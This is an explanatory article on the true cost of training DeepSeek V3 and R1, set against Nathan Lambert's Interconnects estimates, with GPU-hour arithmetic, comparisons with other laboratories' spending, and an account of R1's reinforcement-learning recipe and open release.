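# Interconnects on DeepSeek V3, R1 and the cost of frontier AI models

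## DeepSeek V3 and the case for taking its $5.6 million figure at face value

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024. It was a frontier model, scoring close to the best American models of the day. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put its training cost at $5.576 million. Large American technology companies were then spending billions of dollars a year on AI, and many people took the figure as the new price of building a frontier model. Nathan Lambert, who trained language models for a living, argued in his newsletter Interconnects that this was a misreading, though he did not dispute the computing hours behind the figure.

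### Lambert, DeepSeek and the order of events

Lambert finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2022, worked at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, in October 2023. He recounts his time there in *Farewell Ai2*, written for Interconnects when he left in June 2026. He worked on Ai2's OLMo language models, and in the summer of 2024 he gathered colleagues for Tülu 3, an attempt to start from Meta's Llama 3 base model and beat Meta's own post-training.

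That experience is relevant to the cost question because papers mostly describe the run that worked, while someone who has managed a training project has also seen runs fail and knows roughly how many to expect. It is less helpful here because Lambert specialises in post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. Nearly all of V3's bill went on pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text at large scale.

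DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng runs both. Dylan Patel, head of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed their history with Lambert in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*. In 2021 High-Flyer announced a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and called it the largest in China. It used most of the chips for trading models, then shifted more and more of its effort to language models. DeepSeek still shares computing infrastructure with the fund, so it had substantial computing resources when it reported a $5.6 million training run.

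The main events fall within six weeks:

- 26 December 2024: DeepSeek releases V3 and its technical report.
- 9 January 2025: Lambert publishes Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, in which he puts a year of DeepSeek's operations nearer $500 million.
- 20 January: DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.
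- 21 January: Lambert publishes a second post, on how DeepSeek trained R1.
- 27 January: Nvidia's shares fall steeply.
- Early February: the podcast with Lambert and Patel appears.
- 5 February: Lambert publishes a post on making the United States the home of open-source AI.

### What DeepSeek trained and what it counted

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text the size of a word or part of one. The company used 2,048 H800s. The H800 is Nvidia's version of its H100 chip for China, with slower links between chips, and Nvidia sold it until US export controls barred it in late 2023. (Export controls are the American rules on which AI chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China.)

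DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts. Each of these layers has 256 experts, from which a router picks eight for each token, plus one more that processes every token. A dense model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, uses all its parameters for every token.

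DeepSeek counted the GPU-hours used in three stages of training, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. Pre-training used almost all of them. Context extension then taught the model to handle longer inputs, first 32,000 tokens and then 128,000. Post-training came last and used very few. It included some distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, in this case a model from the R1 series.

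| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $5.6 million figure is a final-run cost, which covers only the rental price of the GPU time used by the training run that produced the released model. DeepSeek reported the GPU hours used but assumed the price of $2 per hour. Lambert pointed out that outsiders do not know whether DeepSeek owns or rents its chips. A lower hourly price would make the estimate much lower. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, assumed $10,000 per GPU per year, a little over $1 an hour, and got $2.9 million for a run of nearly the same length.

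### Checking the hours

Anyone can test the GPU-hours against the published design. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Two of them (a multiplication and an addition) push the token forward through the model, and the other four work backwards to find out how each parameter should change. For V3:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

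The 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training are about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the total number of operations by that figure gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 can in principle do about 990 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and twice that in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for most of the heavy multiplication. The run therefore needed an unremarkable speed, about a third of the chip's 16-bit maximum or a sixth of its 8-bit maximum.

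DeepSeek later published measurements consistent with its account. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded 272.8 billion tokens a day when training V3 on 2,048 GPUs. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. They measured 385 trillion operations per second per chip, somewhat above the rule-of-thumb figure. The rule of thumb gives 222 billion operations per token (six times 37 billion), while they counted 250 billion by including the work of comparing tokens with one another. Zhao, Deng and colleagues work for DeepSeek, so their numbers show that the company's account is internally consistent but cannot independently confirm it.

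Epoch AI, an outside research group, reached the same conclusion in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. It rebuilt the parameter count from the model's public configuration file, repeated the arithmetic above, and found "no evidence they are underreporting costs". If anything, it considered the reported hours high for such a model. It estimated that the run used about 23% of the chips' 8-bit capacity, but it assumed a slower variant of the H800 than the one Zhao and colleagues describe. With the right variant, the share is closer to 17%, which makes the reported hours even easier to believe.

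Press's check is weaker than it looks. His scaling formulas predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and he calls the agreement with DeepSeek's numbers "remarkably good". But he assumed that most of the training used sequences of 32,000 tokens, while DeepSeek reports 4,000 for pre-training. He also counted a multiplication plus an addition as one operation, while the usual convention counts two. These choices shift the estimate in opposite directions, so part of the match is luck.

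This arithmetic can't verify the figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens. Training on twice as much text would have doubled the GPU hours, and nobody outside DeepSeek can check how much it used. V3 is an open-weight model, so people can download its parameters but not its training data. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with their data and training code, such as OLMo. Outsiders could check the training run of such a model. For V3, the best available argument is that 14.8 trillion tokens is ordinary for a model of its size and date, since Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B.

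### The comparison with Llama

Llama 3.1 405B was the obvious comparison, since it was the largest well-known open-weight model when V3 came out and Meta had published its computing budget. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The Llama 3.1 model card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405B model, about eleven times DeepSeek's total. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million.

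V3 also beat Llama on most tests. In DeepSeek's own comparison of the two base models (the versions before post-training), V3 scored 87.1 to Llama's 84.4 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and 61.6 to 49.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama stayed ahead on some reading-comprehension tests. A company's tests of its own product deserve some skepticism, but Lambert could also cite Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one, which had placed V3 in its top ten.

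Dividing Meta's operations by its GPU-hours also gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, so both companies got the same useful speed out of each GPU. DeepSeek's bill was smaller because V3 needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token. Most of the eleven-fold saving in GPU-hours therefore follows from a design choice that anyone can inspect in the released weights. The design does not by itself explain how a model trained with so little arithmetic came out so good. Epoch AI notes that even the much smaller Llama 3 70B took about twice V3's computing and did clearly worse. It credits the difference to V3's better architecture, and perhaps to better data.

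### The engineering behind the number

In his January post, Lambert lists five advances in DeepSeek's training and says it's debatable which contributed most. On the podcast, Patel gives most of the credit to two, mixture of experts and latent attention.

A mixture of experts saves arithmetic only if the work spreads evenly. Without correction, the router can learn to send nearly everything to a few experts, while the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which reduces accuracy somewhat. DeepSeek relied mainly on a gentler method. It gives each expert a small bias that affects only the routing, and after every training step it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

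Multi-head latent attention saves memory. To produce each new token, a language model uses stored numbers ("keys" and "values") for every earlier token. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 of these numbers per token in each layer, while DeepSeek's version compresses them into 576. Zhao and colleagues calculate that this comes to 70 kilobytes per token across the whole model, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. The saving mainly helps inference, the running of a trained model to answer users, so it probably does more to explain DeepSeek's low prices than to explain the $5.576 million training figure.

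Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the next two tokens at each position instead of one, which gets more training signal out of the same text. When DeepSeek tested it on a trial model with 229 billion parameters, the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 44.5 to 53.7, while the MMLU score fell by about a point. The extra component can be removed after training or kept to draft tokens ahead, which speeds up the answers.

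Partial 8-bit training stores and multiplies many of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which in theory doubles the speed. It risks rounding error, because a single outlier forces a coarse scale on every number scaled with it. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and added up the results in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of V3 in higher precision, so Lambert puts the real gain at less than double.

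The custom communication code compensates for the H800's slower links, which run at 400 gigabytes per second within a server, compared with 900 for the H100. The model's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to move between them. Epoch AI estimated that one leg of this traffic would take 11 days over the even slower links between servers, and that all the legs together could easily take longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek's programmers limited each token to experts on at most four servers, set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, and scheduled transfers to happen during other calculations. This let a sparse model on restricted chips keep pace, chip for chip, with Meta's dense one. According to Lambert, only three to five other laboratories in the world had done this kind of optimisation well.

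This evidence strongly supports taking the figure at face value, but only as a claim about efficiency. The reported GPU hours are consistent with the model's design, which is public, and DeepSeek has described the engineering that made those hours possible in enough detail for other laboratories to copy. Lambert accepts all of this and calls V3 "extremely good on a per-FLOP comparison to peer models", meaning that it performs very well for the number of operations used to train it. The programmer Simon Willison went further when V3 came out, writing that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. That is true for someone who already has DeepSeek's recipe, data and code, and runs them once without a mistake.

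Right after giving the $5.576 million figure, DeepSeek wrote that it covers only the official training of V3, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". An ablation is a trial run that removes or changes one component to see what it contributes. Ablations are part of experiment compute, the computing spent on trials, failed runs and tests before and around the final run. Lambert later added DeepSeek's sentence to his Interconnects post after a reader pointed it out, and explained that his complaint was mostly with how the public had interpreted the number.

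## What Lambert said the figure leaves out, and how other estimates compare

DeepSeek did not say what its earlier research and ablations had cost. In his Interconnects post of 9 January 2025, Lambert tried to estimate the missing part. He began with the experiments behind V3 and finished with the cost of running all of DeepSeek for a year, which in dollars is twenty or thirty times as much.

Lambert did not withdraw any of these estimates in his later edit about how the public read the number. He also still calls it "deceptive" to price a model by the market rental price of the GPUs used in its final training run.

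### Experiments around the final run

Laboratories rarely test a new idea at full size. They train small models, usually with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and use the results to fit scaling laws, which are formulas for predicting how a larger model will perform. Only ideas that look promising go into the big run. Lambert thought DeepSeek must have done thousands of these small runs, and he estimated that V3's pre-training experiments used two to four times the reported amount of computing. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he described that as accepted practice for any notable model, and there he clearly meant two to four times the computing of the final run, in addition to the final run itself.

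Lambert offered no measurements for the multiplier, but drew on his experience with Tülu 3, for which his team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe. An account like DeepSeek's would include only one of them. V3's final post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, so a thousand runs of that size would cost $10 million, nearly twice the total DeepSeek reported, though most trial runs are probably much smaller. Lambert also pointed to other projects that contributed to V3, including the early R1 model that DeepSeek distilled into it. V3's reported total excludes the cost of building that model.

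Multiplying the $5.3 million pre-training cost by two to four gives $11–21 million, less than the tone of the debate suggests. Adding V3's reported cost brings the total to about $16–27 million.

The experiments also don't require a large fleet. On the same 2,048 H800s, they would take between 108 and 217 days and the reported training about 57, so DeepSeek could have done both within a year. Lambert's multiplier therefore gives no reason to think that V3 itself cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An argument for that figure would have to draw on everything else the company owned and did.

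Lambert's institute has since measured the ratio for Olmo 3, its family of fully open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*). Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, 4.6 times as much as the final runs. For pre-training alone the ratio was 2.2, near the bottom of Lambert's range. Much of the rest went on mid-training, a later stage that uses selected data, and on choosing the mixture of data. For that work, the team spent 2.4 million GPU-hours on trials and 62,000 on the final runs.

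At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole Olmo 3 effort cost $16.7 million, including $3 million for the final runs. The project's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives $2.75 million for the 32-billion-parameter model, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100s. It cites V3's $5.576 million as an example of the usual practice of reporting cost as a single dollar figure, and offers elapsed time as a more representative measure. Taking the $2.75 million as the cost of the whole Olmo 3 project would repeat the mistake Lambert complained of with V3.

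The ratio varies, though. An earlier paper led by Morrison, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), puts the impact of development at about half that of training. The 2026 paper describes the same result as half of the total, which would make the two equal. Either way, it is below Lambert's range. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra stages in newer training pipelines, each of which needs its own experiments. V3's multiplier could be lower because its post-training was light, or higher because it had an unusual architecture and used new 8-bit arithmetic. Two to four times is a reasonable guess for V3, and nobody outside DeepSeek can narrow it.

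### A year of the whole company

To reach his larger number, Lambert started with DeepSeek's chips. He thought the 2,048 H800s were probably its best cluster for pre-training and that it had many more GPUs elsewhere. He cited two estimates of the total, 20,000 from the newsletter ChinaTalk and 50,000 from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. He gave both in "A100 equivalents"; the A100 is the GPU generation before the H100.

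He then estimated the total cost of ownership. At $30,000 for each H100, he wrote, the chips in a large cluster probably cost over $1 billion. Electricity adds more than $10 million a year. The V3 paper lists 139 technical authors, whose pay could easily exceed another $10 million. He concluded that operating DeepSeek for a year would cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, and easily $1 billion or more if the company were in the United States.

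Electricity and pay, at the amounts he gave, are small change in a total of $500 million. Nearly all of it has to be chips. Pricing everything at DeepSeek's own $2 per GPU-hour shows how the answer depends on how much hardware is counted, and for how long:

| What is priced | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3's reported training | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| The same, plus experiments at two to four times pre-training | 8–13 million | $16–27 million |
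| 2,048 GPUs for a year | 18 million | $36 million |
| 10,000 GPUs for a year | 88 million | $175 million |
| 50,000 GPUs for a year | 438 million | $876 million |

The $5.6 million covers one training run, while the $500 million covers a year of running the laboratory, including work on R1, serving users and failed experiments. Lambert does not show how he reached $500 million, but at this rate it would rent about 28,500 GPUs for a year, which falls between his two fleet estimates.

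The $1 billion figure for chips is the weakest step. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and an A100 about 312 trillion, so 50,000 A100 equivalents are about 16,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, those would cost about $470 million, and the lower estimate of the fleet would cost $190 million. At that price, $1 billion of chips would be more than 33,000 H100s.

The unit is probably wrong, and the dollar figure is probably close to what Lambert intended. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues say in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. Dario Amodei put the price of that many Hopper chips at around $1 billion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, and relied on press reports for the count.

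Patel and colleagues believe the fleet included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s, so H20s would make up most of the 50,000. H20s are poorly suited to training, so the total overstates DeepSeek's training capacity. High-Flyer's trading and DeepSeek's service to users also used part of the fleet.

Patel and colleagues are confident that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware over the company's whole history, a figure that is easy to confuse with Lambert's $500 million for all costs in a single year. They also estimate $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for operating them. If both cover a four-year life, a common assumption for GPUs, the fleet costs about $640 million a year. This is close to Lambert's estimate but only weakly confirms it, because he took his upper chip count from Patel.

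DeepSeek and High-Flyer have publicly acknowledged far fewer chips: the 10,000 A100s of 2021 and the 2,048 H800s. Renting even those would cost about $210 million a year at $2 an hour per chip, and less at realistic A100 prices. So if most of the old chips were still in use for AI research, the company's own statements put the annual cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Reaching $500 million requires Patel's chip count or one close to it.

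Lambert said he did not know what it costs to do business in China. His pay figure looks like a bare minimum, since $10 million split among 139 people is about $72,000 each. Patel and colleagues mention alleged offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates. If all of the roughly 150 employees earned $1.3 million, which they surely don't, pay would total $195 million. So uncertainty about pay could change the total noticeably, though less than uncertainty about chips does.

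### What other companies' accounts show

DeepSeek has published no accounts that would settle the matter, but disclosures by two Chinese competitors provide some evidence. MiniMax and Z.ai had to report their spending on computing for research and development when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) collected the figures in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Both amounts exclude salaries, and Z.ai's also excludes hardware the company owns.

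That makes $5.6 million look absurdly low as the annual cost of a Chinese laboratory of the period, and $500 million look high unless DeepSeek had several times its competitors' computing power.

Denain and Wu mainly wanted to know how much of this spending went to final training runs. They calculated the computation used to train each released model and priced it at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

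According to a breakdown Epoch AI published in 2025, final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development. Press reports of OpenAI's finances gave $3 billion for training in 2024 and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which meant OpenAI had actually spent $2 billion on research, for a total of $5 billion. The final runs of GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the other models released around then cost about $500 million.

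These inputs are rough. The OpenAI documents dated from September 2024 and included projections for the rest of the year, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 allowed for 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. But the conclusion holds even if the inputs are off by a fair amount. If research cost only $1 billion, the final runs' share would rise to only about an eighth.

Other research computing was about 3.4 times that of the final runs at MiniMax, 7 times at Z.ai and 9 times at OpenAI. Only MiniMax falls within Lambert's range of two to four times, mostly because of one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Without that model, the final runs' share at MiniMax drops to about 12%. However, the company figures include unreleased models and research for later ones, while Lambert's range covers only pre-training experiments for V3. Applying the three companies' shares to V3's $5.6 million would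 give $25–58 million. This is a better guess at V3's research computing than either of the famous numbers, but it assumes that DeepSeek worked like these companies.

DeepSeek may have needed fewer experiments than the companies it was following. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, written soon after R1 appeared, accepts Lambert's point that V3's full cost was much higher than reported, but adds that imitating is easier than pioneering. A company that already knows what works can skip many experiments. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their computing into final runs. MiniMax fitted this pattern but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

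### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

Most of these estimates concern the costs around the final run. Epoch AI's reconstruction of V3 found the reported hours credible, but it covers only the run itself and explicitly excludes experiments, staff and overhead. It is compatible with everything Lambert wrote. Amodei raised a different objection, taking the $6 million at face value and arguing that it was about what one should have expected.

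Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the cost of training a model of a given quality, by his guess about fourfold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train and was seven to ten months older than V3, so by V3's release, he wrote, an equally good model should have cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models, by as much as a twofold difference in computing would make. He concluded that a model about eight times cheaper would be normal and that V3 was "on-trend at best".

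The numbers roughly work if read generously. A rate of fourfold a year compounds to a factor of 2.2 over seven months and 3.2 over ten. Doubling that to account for quality gives 4.5 to 6.3, somewhat short of eight. Since V3 cost $5.6 million, an earlier model on the same trend would have cost $25–35 million, which reasonably fits "a few $10M's". But the result depends on the factor of two for quality, which is Amodei's judgement of a competitor's product, and on a Sonnet cost that he declined to state exactly. He was also writing to defend export controls, a policy that DeepSeek's success seemed to undermine.

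The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B weakens his argument. Meta released that model only five months before V3, and a fourfold annual decline in costs would reduce them by less than a factor of two in that time. V3 used one-eleventh as many GPU-hours and did better on most tests. The obvious reply is that Llama was an expensive design for its date and that Anthropic's models were a better guide to the frontier. V3 may have been near the trend set by the best closed laboratories and still far ahead of any model with public costs.

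Patel and colleagues make a similar argument about timing, noting that GPT-4o, which V3 beat on many tests, was already seven months old. They still credit DeepSeek with being the first to reach that level of capability at that cost.

Amodei also claimed that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was "not vastly different" from that of American labs, which goes further than the evidence. He based this on chip counts, guessing that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. But OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, ten times Lambert's estimate for all of DeepSeek.

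His prediction of what companies would do with the savings has held up better. He expected them to spend at least as much as before and train better models. Epoch AI reported a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research computing in 2025. According to Epoch AI's later survey of who uses AI chips, OpenAI committed to roughly $50 billion of computing for all purposes for 2026.

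### Lambert's forecast of a real $5.5 million model

Lambert ended his January post by predicting that in "a few years" someone would be able to train a model as good as V3 for about $5.5 million. In his view, a newcomer at the time would still have to rebuild DeepSeek's data and code or hire people who could.

Six months later, in Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*, Lambert called for a fully open model at V3's scale within two years and estimated that it would cost $100–500 million, mostly for computing. That total is 18 to 90 times V3's reported training cost, but over two years it comes to $50–250 million a year, well below his figure for DeepSeek. Lambert was proposing a budget to potential backers, not reporting a measured cost. The budget also had to cover more than one training run, because the project would need to work out and publish the data and methods that DeepSeek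 kept private.

Arcee AI, a small American company, soon gave a much lower figure. Lambert interviewed its leaders for Interconnects in January 2026, when they released Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Arcee had never trained a comparable model. It put the entire cost at $20 million, including computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. An unfinished version of Trinity Large scored 82 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, where DeepSeek had reported 75.9 for V3. It scored 75 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where DeepSeek had reported 59.1.

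Arcee saved money by following others. It adopted a new training algorithm, Muon, largely because the Chinese model Kimi had already used it successfully, and it worked with a specialist firm on the data. It left out 8-bit training and multi-token prediction, two of V3's advances, to avoid taking too many risks at once. Its aim was also narrower than Lambert's, because it planned to release an open-weight model but not a complete public recipe.

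Arcee's $20 million was the cost of a whole project, but VentureBeat soon reported that the company had committed it to a single 33-day run on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. That would work out at more than $12 per GPU-hour, six times the price DeepSeek assumed, for chips that the same article describes as twice as fast as the previous generation. Readers had made the opposite mistake with DeepSeek V3, taking the $5.6 million cost of one run for the cost of the whole project.

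Some final training runs have already cost less than $5.5 million, but they do not fulfil the forecast. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) list 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, or $4.2 million at $2 an hour. They warn that such figures often cover only the final run. OpenAI's run built on billions of dollars of research.

How soon Lambert's forecast comes true depends on which costs one counts. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, the cost of a $16–27 million project would fall to $5.5 million in about a year, while that of a $500 million laboratory would take more than three. A year after Lambert wrote, Arcee's full cost was still nearly four times his target, but that also covered three smaller models, and the exam scores were well above V3's. For a complete project, "a few years" looks about right and perhaps too cautious.

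## R1's open release, its price and the fall in Nvidia's shares

The $5.576 million figure for V3 had been public for almost four weeks when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and for a month when Nvidia's shares fell. With R1, DeepSeek also offered a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at about a twenty-seventh of the price, and anyone could download its weights.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

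A day after R1's release, Lambert explained DeepSeek's method in Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025). DeepSeek gave a language model problems whose answers a program could check and rewarded it for correct answers, at very large scale. OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, and many researchers had suspected a more elaborate method that involved searching through branching lines of reasoning.

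DeepSeek started with R1-Zero, which it trained from the V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone, meaning trial and error with a reward, and no worked examples to imitate. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper that appeared in Nature that September, give the details. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against tests, and there was also a reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate, marked sections. The training algorithm, called GRPO, then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

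advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those scores. The model learns nothing about correctness from a question it always or never gets right.

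The older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second large network to estimate how well an answer is going. Lambert doubted that the choice between PPO and GRPO mattered much, and guessed that DeepSeek used GRPO because its software handled that algorithm best. DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, reported in the updated *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), mostly supports his doubt. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning.

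Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer without any reward for length, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Lambert's team had usually trained Tülu 3 models for hundreds of steps. He considered the steady improvement with more training more foundational than the better-known finding that models do better when they think for longer.

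R1-Zero was awkward to use, though. It mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore used it to produce training data for R1, which it trained in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the V3 base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct answers, after V3 and human annotators had cleaned them up. DeepSeek calls this the cold start.
2. It ran large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
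3. It had the resulting model write several answers to each of many questions and kept only the good ones, a technique called rejection sampling. It then fine-tuned the base model again, on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 general ones, such as writing and translation.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with general requests, which other models scored for helpfulness and safety.

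Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answers over a reference model's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

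Lambert wrote in January that the cold start made the final model better. These scores, published eight months later, suggest that it mostly made the model more pleasant to use. The cold start lowered the AIME score by 19 points, and DeepSeek needed two more stages to make up the loss. R1 still did worse than R1-Zero on GPQA's science questions, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8 to R1-Zero's 88.1. The comparison isn't quite fair, because late in training R1-Zero could write answers of up to 65,536 tokens, while the cap in R1's first round of reinforcement learning was 32,768. But DeepSeek now describes the motive for the cold start as "primarily product-driven".

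### What DeepSeek kept back, and what R1 cost

Lambert's main complaint in January was that DeepSeek had not released the problems it used for reinforcement learning, which he considered crucial, and had given numbers only for the third stage. It had also said little about how it scaled the rewards or what software it used for training.

The Nature paper and its supplement filled many of these gaps. DeepSeek described the software and listed 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, but released only samples of the data. The list doesn't fit the training schedule. R1-Zero trained on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, which DeepSeek says was 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, more than twice the number on the list. Either R1-Zero trained on data that DeepSeek left out, or one of the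 numbers is wrong.

The supplement also gave R1's training cost for the first time:

| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek ran 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1.

The public read the $294,000 figure much as it had read V3's. CTV News reported that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1, "much lower than figures reported for U.S. rivals". But that amount covers only turning a finished base model into a reasoning model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. Using the unrounded base-model figure, the total is about $5.9 million, which still covers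 only the final runs. DeepSeek mentions preparatory experiments on A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model but doesn't give their cost.

R1's training took about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's. Even if the experiments used ten times as much computing as the final runs, the total cost would be around $3 million. Once a laboratory had a strong base model, teaching it to reason was cheap, which helps explain what happened to the recipe.

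### The open release

Lambert took R1 as confirmation that technical recipes "normally aren't moats", meaning a new method rarely protects the company that found it for long. This has held up well. Kimi 1.5, another Chinese model with a similar aim, came out on the same day as R1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls R1's pipeline the de facto reference implementation for training reasoning models this way. It also calls R1 "fully open-source", which is wrong if the term requires the training data to be public. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*.

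Others didn't have to repeat the whole recipe. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from stage three and released those too. Lambert noted that most researchers could skip R1-Zero and get their starting data from R1 itself. The recipe does not supply the base model, which accounted for most of the cost.

R1's MIT licence allowed this copying. It lets anyone use the model commercially, change it, and train other models on its output, while Meta's Llama licence is more restrictive. In Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI*, Lambert called R1 the closest a permissively licensed language model had come to the frontier, and described American companies racing to host it. By September 2025, R1 was the most popular open-weight model on Hugging Face, with 10.9 million downloads, according to Scientific American.

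It is hard to say how much of this was due to the licence. Lambert thought Llama 3.1 405B had seen weaker uptake because it was hard to run. He also conceded that most people used R1 through other companies' services, such as Perplexity, so they got little direct benefit from the open weights. The licence mattered most to the companies offering those services, because it let them sell DeepSeek's model in competition with DeepSeek.

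Lambert also thought R1 was so close to the frontier partly because DeepSeek released it so fast. DeepSeek seemed to finish a model, spend a week writing the paper and publish both. OpenAI and Anthropic released their models later because they tested them for safety at length and let government institutes examine some of them first. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't measure the effect well. The final runs for R1-Zero and R1 took under twelve days of computing, but DeepSeek had already used a model from the R1 series to help train V3, so some version of R1 existed at least four weeks before the release.

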